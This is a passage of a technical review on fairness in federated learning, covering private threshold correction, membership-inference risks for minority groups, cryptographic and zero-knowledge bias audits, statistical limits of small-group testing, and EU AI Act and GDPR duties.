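1. Each participant uses half its records to estimate how likely a favourable outcome is for people with given characteristics, separately for each group. It adds noise to the estimates, and the server averages them.
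2. Each participant uses the other half to count how many people in each group have scores in each of many narrow ranges, and adds noise to those counts too. The server uses the totals to find how far to shift the two groups' decision thresholds.

The second step arranges the ranges in a tree, with each range made up of two smaller ones. One person's record then affects only one count at each level, so the participant can publish enough detail to compare thousands of thresholds without adding separate noise for each.

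The cost is the extra error compared with the best possible classifier that meets the same fairness limit. For $S$ participants with $N$ records each, Xue and Yu prove that it grows no faster than the sum of four terms, apart from constants and logarithms:

$$(SN)^{-\frac{\beta(1+\gamma)}{2\beta+d}} + (SN^2\varepsilon^2)^{-\frac{\beta(1+\gamma)}{2\beta+2d}} + (SN)^{-\frac{1+\gamma}{2\gamma}} + (SN^2\varepsilon^2)^{-\frac{1+\gamma}{2\gamma}}$$

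Here $d$ is the number of inputs, $\beta$ measures how smoothly the outcome depends on them, and a higher $\gamma$ means fewer people are close to the decision threshold. The last two terms disappear if the best unconstrained classifier already meets the fairness limit. The table gives each term for five participants with 2,000 records each, two inputs, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ equal to 1. The figures leave out the constants, so they show how the terms behave, not the actual error.

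| Source of the cost | Epsilon of 1 | Epsilon of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to classify from limited data | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Doing so privately | 0.004 | 0.017 |
| Finding the fair thresholds | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Doing so privately | 0.00000005 | 0.000005 |

Privacy makes learning the model much harder but correcting the thresholds only slightly harder, because the correction requires only one number. At an epsilon of 1, using ten inputs instead of two would raise each of the first two terms to about 0.22 and leave the fairness terms unchanged. If these conditions hold, a federation that can train a model privately can probably also make the fairness correction.

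The formula also quantifies the disadvantage of keeping the data apart. At an epsilon of 1, $SN^2\varepsilon^2$ is 20 million for five participants with 2,000 records each and 100 million for one organisation with all 10,000. In a simulation that divided 7,200 records among one to five participants, the error rate rose with the number of participants.

Xue and Yu simulated four to six participants with epsilons from 0.75 to 10, where a lower epsilon means stronger privacy. The fairness correction largely kept the gap within its limit, and stronger privacy mainly increased the error rate. Tests on real census and law-school data showed the same pattern, but they had a single data holder.

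However, the theory assumes that all participants serve statistically identical populations and that no group is very small, which rules out the cases where noise does most harm. For a single data holder, Xue and Yu's simpler algorithm adds noise directly to the measured gap, with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{2\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\min(n_0, n_1)\,\varepsilon},$$

where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the sizes of the two groups in the half of the data used to set the thresholds. At an epsilon of 1 and a $\delta$ of 0.00001, this is 0.002 if the smaller group has 4,000 people and 0.24 if it has 40. A million records from the larger group would not reduce it.

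### Who is most exposed to attack

Bendoukha and colleagues cite earlier studies in which privacy attacks succeeded about 20% more often against minority groups. A model has few similar records to learn from in these groups, so it is more likely to memorise individual ones. An attacker can then tell that a record was in the training data because the model is unusually confident about it.

Strong differential privacy limits this inequality because the same guarantee covers every record. If an attacker guesses whether a record was in the training data, and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the attacker can be right at most $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$ of the time when $\delta$ is zero. At an epsilon of 0.1 the maximum is 52.5%, so no group can be much more exposed than another. At an epsilon of 4 it is 98%, which leaves room for large differences.

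The attack that Bendoukha and colleagues built on fairness scores starts from the width of the target model's gap between groups and has three steps:

1. The attacker generates artificial records with a similar amount of bias.
2. It trains "shadow" models on them, which imitate the target and whose training records it knows.
3. It trains a further model to tell, from a shadow model's predictions, which records were in the training data, and applies this to the target.

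On the Adult data, the attack's accuracy rose from 0.50, no better than guessing, to 0.63 when the shadow models' equal opportunity gap was matched to the target model's.

The weight each participant gets in the average also affects how much the model reveals about that participant's records. Bendoukha and colleagues trained a shared model for two participants with fixed weights of 0.9 and 0.1. After 200 rounds, the model treated the low-weight participant's records almost like records outside the training data, while its confidence on the other participant's records revealed that they had been used in training. Some fairness corrections therefore conflict directly with privacy. If a federation gives more weight to a hospital that serves a neglected minority, the model may serve those patients better but also reveal more about them.

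FinP tries to distribute the risk more evenly, and it does so by moving weight in the opposite direction. Zhao, Srewa and Elmalaki study an attack in which the server guesses which participant a record came from, by checking whose model predicts it best. Participants with unusual data are easier to identify because their models fit that data too closely. Each participant therefore reports two measures of how sharply its loss rises when its parameters change, which is a sign of this overfitting. The server turns them into a score $\rho_k$ between 0 and 1, based on how far the participant's measures are from everyone else's. A high score brings a stronger penalty on overfitting in the participant's next round of training and a lower weight in the average:

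$$\alpha_k = \frac{1-\rho_k}{\sum_j (1-\rho_j)}$$

Zhao and colleagues tested FinP on motion data from 30 people, treating each person as a participant. The standard deviation of the attack's success across people, divided by the mean, fell only from 0.94 to 0.89. The difference between the most and least exposed person fell by about 5%, to 0.52. Across all their datasets, they report reductions in disparity of up to 57%, with accuracy within 1.75% of ordinary federated training. They compared individual participants, not demographic groups, so the results do not show that minorities became safer.

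The score also wrongly penalises a participant that overfits much less than the rest, because it measures distance from the other participants in either direction. If three hospitals have values of 10, 10 and 2 on both measures, their scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the third hospital, whose model overfits least, gets a weight of zero. Even when the score correctly identifies a vulnerable participant, a low weight protects its patients partly because the shared model learns less about them.

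Privacy and fairness do not always conflict. In their review of work on centralised training, Bendoukha and colleagues cite Kulynych and colleagues, who found that bias corrections could reduce the difference in exposure between groups, and that differentially private training also limited it. They also cite experiments by Tian and colleagues in which most attacks were much less accurate against models trained with a fairness correction. Such a correction may reduce how much a model memorises a small group's data, whereas simply giving the group more weight may increase it.

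The choice of private training method can also affect fairness. Uniyal and colleagues, also cited in that review, compared DP-SGD with PATE, in which many models trained on separate parts of the data vote on how to label new records. PATE adds noise to the votes and trains a "student" model on the results. These student models were fairer between groups than models trained with DP-SGD. Each hospital could train one of the voting models on its own patients' data, but training the student requires unlabelled records that are not private, which a medical federation may not have.

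## Auditing a shared model for bias without opening the data

To measure a model's bias, an auditor needs to know each person's protected attribute, the model's decision and, for equal opportunity or equalised odds, the true outcome. In a federation, nobody holds this information for everyone. An auditor can still audit the shared model in four main ways, which differ in whom the participants have to trust.

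| Type of audit | Who sees what | What it establishes | What could still be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants test the model locally and report their gaps | Each participant sees its own records, and the server sees every reported gap | The local gaps, if the reports are honest | Any reported gap |
| Participants send encrypted counts, which the server adds up | The participants and the server see only totals | The global gap that the counts imply | Any participant's counts |
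| Servers run a hidden model on hidden test records | The investigator sees only the final rates | The model's gap on those records | The records, and whether the owner really uses that model |
| The model's owner supplies a zero-knowledge proof | The public sees the result and the proof | That the owner calculated the result correctly | The data behind the result, and whether the result measures bias well |

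### Local tests and encrypted counts

Local testing takes little extra work, because every participant already has the shared model. But nobody else can check the result, and a participant could test the model only on the records where the model does best. If the reports are unencrypted, as in *Fairis*, whoever runs the server can also see which participants are more biased than others. Even if every participant reports its local gap honestly, the global gap can't be calculated from the local gaps alone.

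Encrypted counts do give the global gap. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (Ali, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) presents CryptoFair-FL, a system in which each participant sends the server four noisy, encrypted counts of how many people the model approved and refused in each of two groups. Several participants must cooperate to decrypt the totals.

Ali and colleagues want their system to detect participants who submit false counts, but their check is weak. Each participant proves that every count lies between zero and its number of records. This would catch a lender with 1,000 applicants that reported 5,000 approved women. It would miss one that approved 360 of 600 men and 100 of 400 women, but reported 240 approved women and 160 refused ones. Every count is within the permitted range, and the lender's reported gap is zero instead of 0.35. As described,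 the check also treats each count separately, so the four need not add up to the number of applicants.

*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn uses encrypted sums to look for racial bias in its recommendations. One team holds information on members' race, and another holds the model's scores and outcomes. The teams match their members under encryption. The team with the race data then adds up encrypted values for each racial group, and the other team decrypts only the totals. LinkedIn's use of the method shows that it works on an industrial scale, but both teams belong to one company and have less reason to deceive each other than competing banks would.

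### Testing a hidden model on hidden records

An outside investigator, such as a regulator, may have suitable test records but no right to see the model. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets the investigator test the model on those records while keeping both the records and the model private.

Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018), in *Blind Justice*, designed such an audit for a company and a regulator. Each customer splits their protected attribute into two random-looking numbers and sends one to the company and the other to the regulator. Neither can read the attribute unless they collude. The regulator sees the customers' other data but not the model. The company and the regulator then run a joint calculation, from which both learn whether the model passes. On five datasets, this took between 0.25 and 0.83 seconds.

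The audit is fast partly because it compares the groups' average scores instead of their approval rates, which are the real measure of fairness. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a score above zero. Four women score 3, −1, −1 and −1, and four men score −3, 1, 1 and 1. Both averages are zero, so the model passes, but it approves one woman in four and three men in four. A company could also divide all the model's parameters by 100, which would shrink the difference in average scores by the same factor without changing any decision. Kilbertus and colleagues found that one of the training methods they tried met the fairness limit simply by shrinking the parameters.

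A company could also have a fair model certified and then use a different one. To deter this, the regulator keeps a short digital fingerprint of the certified model. A customer who is refused a loan can ask the regulator to check whether the certified model would have made the same decision. This catches the company only if somebody challenges a decision that changed because of the switch, and applicants whom the unfair model wrongly approves have no reason to complain.

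Pentyala, Melanson and colleagues (2022), in *PrivFair*, hide all the test data and count actual decisions. Their audit has four steps:

1. The model's owner splits the parameters into random-looking pieces and the investigator does the same with the test records. Both distribute the pieces among two or three servers.
2. The servers run the model on each record without being able to read either.
3. They compare the hidden decisions with the hidden true outcomes and calculate the rates for each group.
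4. They send their pieces of the rates to the investigator, who combines them.

The time this takes depends on the size of the model and on how much the servers trust one another.

| Test | Three servers that follow the rules | Two servers, one of which may break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 200 loan applicants, model with 47 parameters | 1.4 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 56 photographs, model with 1.48 million parameters | 30 seconds | 11.9 hours |

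Running the model takes nearly all of this time. In the longest test, the fairness calculation took less than four minutes. Since the time grows in proportion to the number of records, testing 5,600 photographs would take about 50 minutes in the fastest arrangement and seven weeks in the most secure one.

Participants in a federation already have the model, so in an internal audit they can avoid the slow step by running the model on their own records in the ordinary way and encrypting only the counts. An MPC audit is worth the extra time when the investigator is an outsider, or when the participants do not trust one another to run the model honestly.

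### Proving a result without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets the owner of a model convince anyone of a result without a joint calculation. The owner first publishes a commitment, which fixes the model without revealing it. The simplest approach is then to prove the model's decision on every record in a test set, followed by the gap between groups.

Producing such a proof can be very slow for large models. *FAIRZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an earlier system, which tests a sample of decisions, would take 115 days for a network with 42.5 million parameters. The paper's own system, FairZK, produced a proof for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds on a laptop.

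FairZK is faster because it does not run the model on a test set. It calculates an upper limit on the gap from the model's parameters and two aggregate facts about each input $i$: the difference between the two groups' averages, $\delta_i$, and the furthest that anyone's value lies from their own group's average, $\Delta_i$. These facts could come from published census tables or from a private dataset, with a separate proof that the data's owner calculated them correctly. For logistic regression, a simple model that gives each input a weight $w_i$ and converts the weighted sum into a probability, the limit is

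$$\frac{1}{4}\left|\sum_i w_i \delta_i\right| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |w_i|\,\Delta_i.$$

The first term reflects the difference between the groups' average scores, and the second accounts for variation within each group. Suppose a model has two inputs with weights of 2 and −1. The groups' averages differ by 0.1 on the first input and 0.2 on the second, and nobody is more than 0.5 from their group's average on either. The first term is 2 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.2 = 0. But the second is 0.75, so the proof cannot rule out a gap of up to 0.75 between the groups, even though their average scores are identical.

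For a neural network, FairZK repeats a similar calculation for each layer, which makes the limit much looser. The table compares FairZK's limits with the demographic parity gaps that Zhang and colleagues measured between men and women on the Adult census data.

| Model | Measured gap | FairZK's upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, least fair | 0.192 | 10.32 |
| Logistic regression, fairest | 0.048 | 1.17 |
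| Neural network, least fair | 0.138 | 98.37 |
| Neural network, fairer | 0.095 | 56.99 |
| Neural network, fairest | 0.007 | 54.79 |

No gap can exceed 1, so an upper limit above 1 rules nothing out. Every limit that Zhang and colleagues report, on this dataset and two others, is above 1. The 343-second proof therefore guarantees only that the owner did the calculation correctly, not that the model is fair.

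Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the limits are loose and suggest using them as scores to compare models with the same architecture. The scores are crude even for this purpose. Between the last two networks in the table, the measured gap fell by 93% but the score fell by only 4%. The limits also apply to average probabilities, not to decisions. If a model gave every man a probability of 0.51 and every woman 0.49, the averages would differ by 0.02, but a lender with a threshold of 0.50 would approve all the men and none of the women.

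Many federations do not need this shortcut. Zhang and colleagues made the network with 47 million parameters larger than its census data required, to test FairZK's speed. For an ordinary three-layer network on the same data, they found that directly proving the model's decisions on all 45,222 records took 40 seconds. A bank with a model of that size could therefore prove the model's actual gap on a specific set of people, which is far more informative than a loose upper limit.

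Participants can also use zero-knowledge proofs to back up their local tests. In *ZKP-FedEval* (Commey, Appiah and colleagues, 2025), each participant proves that the shared model's average loss on its own records is below a threshold, and the server counts the valid proofs. Loss does not measure group fairness, but the same design could cover the gap between groups in each participant's records. Each proof took half a second or less and was smaller than a kilobyte.

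However, the version that Commey and colleagues tested proves only that the number a participant enters is below the threshold, not that the participant calculated it from the model and its data. A participant with a loss of 3 could enter 0.4 and produce a valid proof. Commey and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A complete version would have to cover the model's whole calculation, which is much harder. Participants would also have to commit to their test records in advance, or they could choose the records on which the model does best.

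### How audit answers reveal people's groups

Encryption protects an audit's input data, but the result can still reveal individuals' protected attributes. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2023) considers a company whose developers are not allowed to see race or sex. A compliance team holds these attributes and tells the developers the demographic parity gap of any model they submit. The developers know everything else about the people in the test data.

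Suppose the test data covers 600 men and 400 women, and the audit reports the gap between their approval rates, calculated as the men's rate minus the women's. A developer submits a model, then a second version that differs only in approving one applicant whom the first rejected. The gap rises by 1/600 (about 0.0017) if the applicant is a man and falls by 1/400 (0.0025) if the applicant is a woman, so the developer can work out the applicant's sex by comparing the two results.

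Repeating this for everyone takes about one query per person, but far fewer when one group is small. Hamman and colleagues used compressed sensing, which reconstructs a long list from a few measurements when most of its entries are zero. In a test with 100 people from the Adult data, about 10% of them Black and the rest White, 40 queries revealed everyone's race. For 1,000 people it took 400 queries. The models in the smaller test differed only by small random changes to their predictions and were about 86% accurate on average, so they could have passed for ordinary attempts to improve a model. Withholding the direction of the gap does not prevent this, because its size alone is enough to sort people into two groups.

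The attack works only if whoever chooses the models knows the individual test records. A lender that relies on an outside body for data on its customers' race could target a particular customer, but a server that has never seen any records could not. LinkedIn's defences against similar attacks include a minimum group size and a ban on certain measurements.

A more general defence is to add noise to each answer, as in differential privacy. Standard Laplace noise must be large enough for the worst possible dataset, in which one group has only two members and a single person can shift the gap by about 0.5. At an epsilon of 1, this makes the typical error 0.35, even if the real groups have 600 and 400 members.

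Hamman and colleagues instead fit the noise to the actual dataset. They calculate how much one person could change the gap in this dataset, and also consider other datasets, which count for less the more they differ from the real one. For a single query, with $N_0$ people in the smaller group, $N_1$ in the larger and $n$ in total, the result is

$$S = \max\left(\frac{1}{N_1+1}+\frac{1}{N_0},\;\; e^{-\varepsilon (N_0-2)/6}\left(\frac{1}{n-1}+\frac{1}{2}\right)\right).$$

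The noise is $6S/\varepsilon$ multiplied by a random number from a Cauchy distribution, which is usually small but occasionally very large. For 600 men and 400 women, $S$ is 0.0042. With $\varepsilon = 1$, half of all answers are within 0.025 of the true gap, but about 6% are off by more than 0.25.

For a fixed total epsilon, the error rises steeply with the number of queries. If a total epsilon of 1 has to cover 40 queries about the same 1,000 people, the formula gives a typical error of about 23, although no gap can exceed 1. Raising epsilon to 10 reduces the error to 0.10 but weakens the privacy guarantee. Hamman and colleagues report much smaller errors in their experiments than the formula gives. For 40 queries about 100 people at an epsilon of 10, their average error is 0.012, while the formula gives a typical error of about 9. A federation that uses this defence should expect only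 a few useful answers.

### When there are too few people to tell

Even an exact and honest answer describes only the people in the test data. If an audit covers 40 people from one group and 400 from another, and the model approves about half of each, the 95% margin of error for the gap is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{40}+\frac{0.25}{400}} \approx 0.16.$$

With a margin of 0.16, a measured gap of 0.10 against women could reflect a true gap of 0.26, or a gap of 0.06 in their favour. Adding people from the larger group would barely narrow the margin, which would still be 0.155 with a million of them. Equal opportunity compares only people who merit a favourable decision. If they make up half of each group, the margin rises to 0.23.

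A strict pass mark does not make an audit reliable when a group has so few people. Suppose a regulator requires a measured gap below 0.05. With groups of 40 and 400 people, a model with no true gap would fail more than half the time, while a model with a true gap of 0.15 would pass about one time in ten. A zero-knowledge proof that the measured gap is below 0.05 would be valid whenever a model passed, including when the biased model passed by chance.

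A federation can measure the global gap more precisely than any one member can. If ten hospitals each test 40 people from one group and 400 from the other, adding up their counts reduces the margin of error for the global gap from 0.16 to 0.05, but the margin for each local gap is still 0.16. If each hospital checks its own gap at the 95% level, there is a 40% chance of at least one false alarm even when the model is fair everywhere.

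Some groups are too small for any test of this kind. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme the decisions about a group must be before they count as evidence of bias. For example, a model might reject half of all applicants, including all four from a certain group. This would happen by chance 6% of the time, so even the worst possible result for the group falls short of the usual 5% standard.

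*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) tested how often an audit would confirm a gap of 0.15 that the researchers had planted in the data. The audit confirmed the gap in about 9% of runs when the affected group had 5 people, and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating an unconfirmed gap as unresolved. If someone suspects harm to a very small group, the auditor should examine how the organisation makes its decisions and which inputs the model uses. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) adds that most methods for measuring uncertainty about a gap do not specify when to correct the model, keep monitoring it or collect more data.

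### Agreeing on what to measure

Participants also have to agree on what the audit should measure. Wibaut, Dunning and van Egmond, researchers at the Dutch research organisation TNO, discuss this in *Challenges in Algorithmic Fairness when using Multi-Party Computation Models*, using the example of three banks that train a credit-risk model with MPC. Their position paper has no experiments, but the obstacles it describes would affect most federations.

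The banks' model labels each customer high or low risk, and each bank decides what to do with the label. A bank that refuses loans to high-risk customers should check whether men and women labelled high risk are equally likely to have been labelled wrongly. A bank that lends to everyone but offers extra credit to low-risk customers should check whether the model labels reliable men and reliable women low risk equally often. The same model can pass one check and fail the other, and competition law may prevent the banks from discussing how they use it.

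If one bank finds a gap, the cause could be the model, the choice of measure or the bank's mix of customers. To find out which, the bank would need to know whom the others serve and how they use the model, but MPC keeps that kind of information private. Changing the model to help one bank's customers could also create a problem at another bank.

An audit can also become outdated when the federation retrains its model. Banks learn about repayment only from people who received loans, and a bank that charges high-risk customers more interest may cause some of them to default. Retraining can carry these effects from one bank into the model that all the banks use. Wibaut and colleagues recommend that participants agree in advance on the model's purpose and use, and that they repeat the audit regularly. The researchers leave open who should carry it out, since no bank can see all the data and giving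 an outside auditor full access would defeat the purpose of MPC.

### False labels and attributes

Cryptography can prove that a lender correctly counted the records marked "woman" and "creditworthy", but not that these marks are true. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are creditworthy, but past loan officers wrongly recorded 40 of the women as bad risks. The model learns from these records and approves all the men and the other 60 women. An audit would find that it approves 100% of the applicants recorded as creditworthy of both sexes, so the measured equal opportunity gap is zero. The true gap is 0.40, even though every participant reported honestly and every proof is valid.

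The protected attribute can be wrong too. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race. For the rest, the company estimates the probability of each race from their surname and location, and counts each person partly in each group. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that this can bias the measured gap between racial groups.

For example, suppose that all members are Black or White, and that half have an 80% probability of being Black and the other half a 20% probability. A model approves 50% of Black members and 70% of White members, whatever their surname or location. The weighted calculation would give approval rates of 56.4% and 63.6%, so a gap of 20 percentage points would appear as 7.2. If Black members were instead approved more often than White members with the same surname and location, the calculation would underestimate the approval rate for Black members.

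In the system proposed in Blind Justice (Kilbertus et al.), the regulator can read all the data except the protected attributes, which are encrypted. The paper notes that encrypting the rest as well would only double the computation, but would make it harder for the regulator to check that the data is correct.

An auditor has to open some records to catch false ones. A hospital could let the auditor compare a random sample of its records with the original patient files. If 5% of the records were false, a sample of 60 would include at least one false record about 95% of the time. The auditor would see only 60 patients' data, which limits the loss of privacy. But this check would not find biased decisions that the hospital had recorded accurately.

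## Transparency, legal duties and responsibility among participants

An audit can measure the gap between groups, but the participants still have to decide how large a gap they will accept and who is responsible for it. They usually settle this by contract, with one organisation leading. The law imposes further duties and can also prevent a participant from holding the data that a fairness method needs.

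### Decisions that no algorithm makes

Every correction for bias has settings that someone must choose. For example, FedFACT can hold the global gap to 0.05 and each hospital's gap to 0.10, but the method provides no basis for choosing these limits over others. The last column of the table is an inference from how federations make their other decisions.

| Decision | Why it matters | Who probably makes it |
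|---|---|---|
| Which groups count | A model with no gap between men and women can still have a wide one between younger and older women | The lead participant, within the limits of discrimination law |
| Which gap to limit, and how tightly | Closing a demographic parity gap can mean lending to people who will default | The lead participant and its technical staff |
| Whether the local or the global gap prevails | Participants with different populations may have to sacrifice accuracy to close both | The most influential participants |
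| Who may leave, and on what terms | A departing hospital may hold most of the data on one group | The lawyers who draft the contract |
| Who answers to a person wrongly refused | The error may come from another participant's records | Lawmakers and courts, and the contract where the law is silent |

For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people who work on federations of institutions. All of them said legal contracts governed their projects. The contracts covered the training procedure, the data each member should supply, access to the model and penalties for breaking the rules. Every working federation had a single trusted coordinator, usually the participant that led the consortium. In larger consortia, an "inner circle" of organisations made the decisions, typically those with the most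 technical skill or the largest investment.

Participants with technical skill do not necessarily know which patients a model might harm, and a small clinic outside the inner circle may know more. Voting does not necessarily help, because some blockchain-based consortia weight votes by data volume, computing resources or past participation, according to *Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning* (2025). If the lenders with 9,000 and 1,000 records voted by data volume, the large lender would have 90% of the vote on the fairness target as well as 90% of the weight in the average. The customers would have no vote, which is the kind of omission that Taik and colleagues criticise.

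The fairness problem that Kuo and colleagues list is that some participants resent sharing a model with others that contribute little data. One proposed solution is to require similar amounts of data from everyone. This would exclude a small hospital even if it treated patients the others rarely see.

Leaving a federation is difficult to arrange fairly. A hospital that withdraws can stop sending updates, but the shared model keeps what it learned from earlier updates, and later versions may become less accurate for that hospital's patients. *Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics* notes that many countries let patients revoke consent, so a federation may need a procedure for removing their records from future analyses.

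### What a federation can disclose

A federation can publish details of its training and data without releasing anyone's records. A training log can list who took part in each round, what weight each participant had and which corrections the server applied. Data documentation can cover where each participant's records came from, how many people from each group they include and how the participant defined the outcome. If one lender counts a payment 30 days late as a default and another waits 90 days, the shared model learns from two different definitions, and the training log would not show this.

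Results for each group are the most useful disclosure, but they can compromise privacy when the numbers are small. Suppose a hospital reports that the model missed a disease in both of its patients from a certain group. Anyone who knows who those two patients are can now tell that they had the disease. The hospital could withhold figures for groups of fewer than 20, but bias is already hardest to detect in groups of that size. Ten hospitals with 12 patients each from the same group could instead publish one figure for all 120.

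People outside the group that sets the fairness target also need to know who chose it and why. *FL-APU* (Stricker, 2025) proposes a software design for federations of companies that makes both governance decisions and training runs traceable. To be useful for fairness, a record of these decisions would have to include the limit the federation chose and its reasons for accepting the remaining gap.

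### FactSheets: a signed record of training

Baracaldo, Anwar and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Accountable and Reproducible Federated Learning*, adapted FactSheets to federations. A FactSheet is a document that describes how an organisation built and tested an AI system. In their version, a project owner sets the rules and an auditor checks whether everyone followed them. The project owner might be the lead participant, a consulting firm or a group that represents all the participants. The record builds up in four steps:

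1. The project owner logs the specification, including the training settings, the data format and any fairness correction.
2. Each participant logs a digital fingerprint of its data, the data's origin and the steps it took to prepare them.
3. In every round, the server and the participants each log what they sent and received, and the server logs which updates it combined.
4. Software compares these entries with the project owner's rules and produces a FactSheet for the auditor.

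Every organisation signs its entries with its own cryptographic key, and a shared ledger exposes any later changes to them. If the server used a different update from the one a hospital sent, the server's entry will not match the hospital's. The auditor can also check whether every participant took part in the same number of rounds. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest this check because leaving out participants with data on some ethnic groups could produce a racially biased model.

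A FactSheet can show that a participant logged a fairness correction, but not that the correction worked. Local reweighting, for example, achieves nothing at a participant that serves only one group, even when it runs exactly as specified. Recording the gap before and after the correction would make the FactSheet more informative. In this design, the server also logs each participant's update, which secure aggregation is supposed to hide. A federation that encrypts its updates would have to leave them out of the log, and the auditor could then no longer repeat the averaging.

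*FederatedTrust* (2023), a method for scoring how trustworthy a federation is, treats the completeness of the FactSheet as one measure of accountability. This rewards participants for filling in every field, whether or not the entries are true.

### PoCoFL: proving that participants followed the rules

*PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026) proposed replacing some of these signed claims with zero-knowledge proofs. The participants first agree on policies, rules precise enough for a computer to check. In the basic version, each participant publishes a commitment to its dataset. It then proves that its updated model has a loss below an agreed threshold on those data, and that the dataset is as large as it claims. The server proves that it counted every recorded update exactly once and with the correct weight.

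A lender with 1,000 records therefore could not gain influence by claiming to have 10,000, although it could still add invented customers to its dataset. The table gives the average time for one round in each of three versions of the system.

| Version | What each participant proves | Making the participant's proof | Checking it | Making the server's proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | Its loss is below the threshold | 80 seconds | 0.9 seconds | 121 seconds |
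| Model that learns new tasks over time | It has not forgotten too much about earlier tasks | 542 seconds | 3.9 seconds | 569 seconds |
| Personalised models | Its update follows from the agreed personalisation method | 640 seconds | 3.9 seconds | 524 seconds |

Over 100 rounds, each participant would spend between about 2 and 18 hours making proofs. That may be acceptable for a hospital, but the test had only five participants, and each proof covered only two or four small pictures of handwritten digits. A proof about thousands of medical scans would take far more computing power.

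George and colleagues tested the effect of the rules separately, without generating proofs. In two rounds, a fifth of the 100 participants submitted a model that always answered "0". After 100 rounds, the shared model was 49% accurate when the server rejected updates that broke the loss rule and 33% accurate when it accepted every update.

None of the tested policies concerns group fairness. A federation could add one, such as requiring a gap below 0.05 between groups on each participant's committed records, but the existing loss rule might make bias worse. If the threshold is 0.5 and one hospital has a loss of 0.6 because its patients' disease is harder to predict, the server would reject the hospital's honest updates, and the shared model would learn even less about those patients.

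The proofs also do not establish that the committed data are genuine or representative. A server could discard a hospital's update before recording it and still produce a valid proof for the remaining updates. The version that checks each participant's loss reveals that participant's update to the server. A fourth version encrypts the updates but checks only that they are not too large.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

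The AI Act places most duties concerning data on the provider, which is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name. For high-risk systems, which include credit scoring and many medical devices, Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination and to take steps to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people the system is for.

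In a federation, nobody can examine all the data, and it may be unclear who the provider is. The coordinator could be the provider if it supplies the model under its own name, and so could each hospital that puts the model into use under its own name. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and any outside supplier of a model or component to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. A federation could use such an agreement to require evidence of bias checks from every participant.

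The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation does not specify whether routine retraining of a federated model counts as a significant change.

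The rules on sensitive data have already changed. Article 10(5) of the original Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus deleted that paragraph and replaced it with Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. The new article also covers deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, and it extends to systems and models that are not high-risk. A hospital that merely uses a federation's model can therefore rely on the exception itself. The processing must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply:

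- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security and privacy measures.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
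- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data.

The European Commission had proposed a weaker test that only required the processing to be necessary. In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies recommended keeping the strict test, the National Law Review reported. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) that the legislators restored the strict test.

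The ban on access by other parties suits local correction, because each participant keeps its own records. Under this exception, participants cannot send people's race to the coordinator or an outside auditor. Sending a total is safer if it is large enough not to identify anyone. The duty to delete is a problem for LoGoFair and similar methods, which need to know every new applicant's group to choose the right threshold. Correction during training needs this information only until training ends, although each later audit needs it again.

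Article 4a permits the use of sensitive data, but this exception alone does not help a hospital measure a gap between ethnic groups if it never recorded its patients' ethnicity.

### Data protection and joint responsibility

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data on race, ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and several other matters unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on this list, so a European bank can measure a gap between men and women under the ordinary rules for personal data, but it needs an exception to measure one between ethnic groups. One exception covers processing for a substantial public interest with a basis in law, and the European Union states in the preamble to the Omnibus that detecting and correcting bias is such an interest. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative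 process in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

Organisations that jointly decide why and how to process personal data are joint controllers under Article 26 of the GDPR. Participants that design a training procedure together probably qualify, although none of them sees the others' records. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2018 that a joint controller need not have access to the data. Joint controllers must agree on who handles which duties and make the essence of that agreement available to the people whose data they process. Those people can exercise their rights against any of the controllers, regardless of the agreement's terms.

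A bank that uses the finished model to refuse a loan is responsible for its own decision. If the decision was fully automated, Article 22 of the GDPR generally gives the customer the right to contest it and to have a person review it. The bank cannot refer the customer to the federation instead. But it may be unable to explain an error that the model learned from a competitor's records, so the contract between the participants should oblige all of them to help investigate complaints.

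Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, published *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* in June 2025 together with the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions. The report is factual and does not take a policy position. The two bodies warn federations not to assume that updates or finished models are anonymous, and recommend assessing each case separately. If an update reveals a patient's ethnicity, sharing it could break Article 4a's ban on access by other parties, even though the hospital never shared the patient's record.

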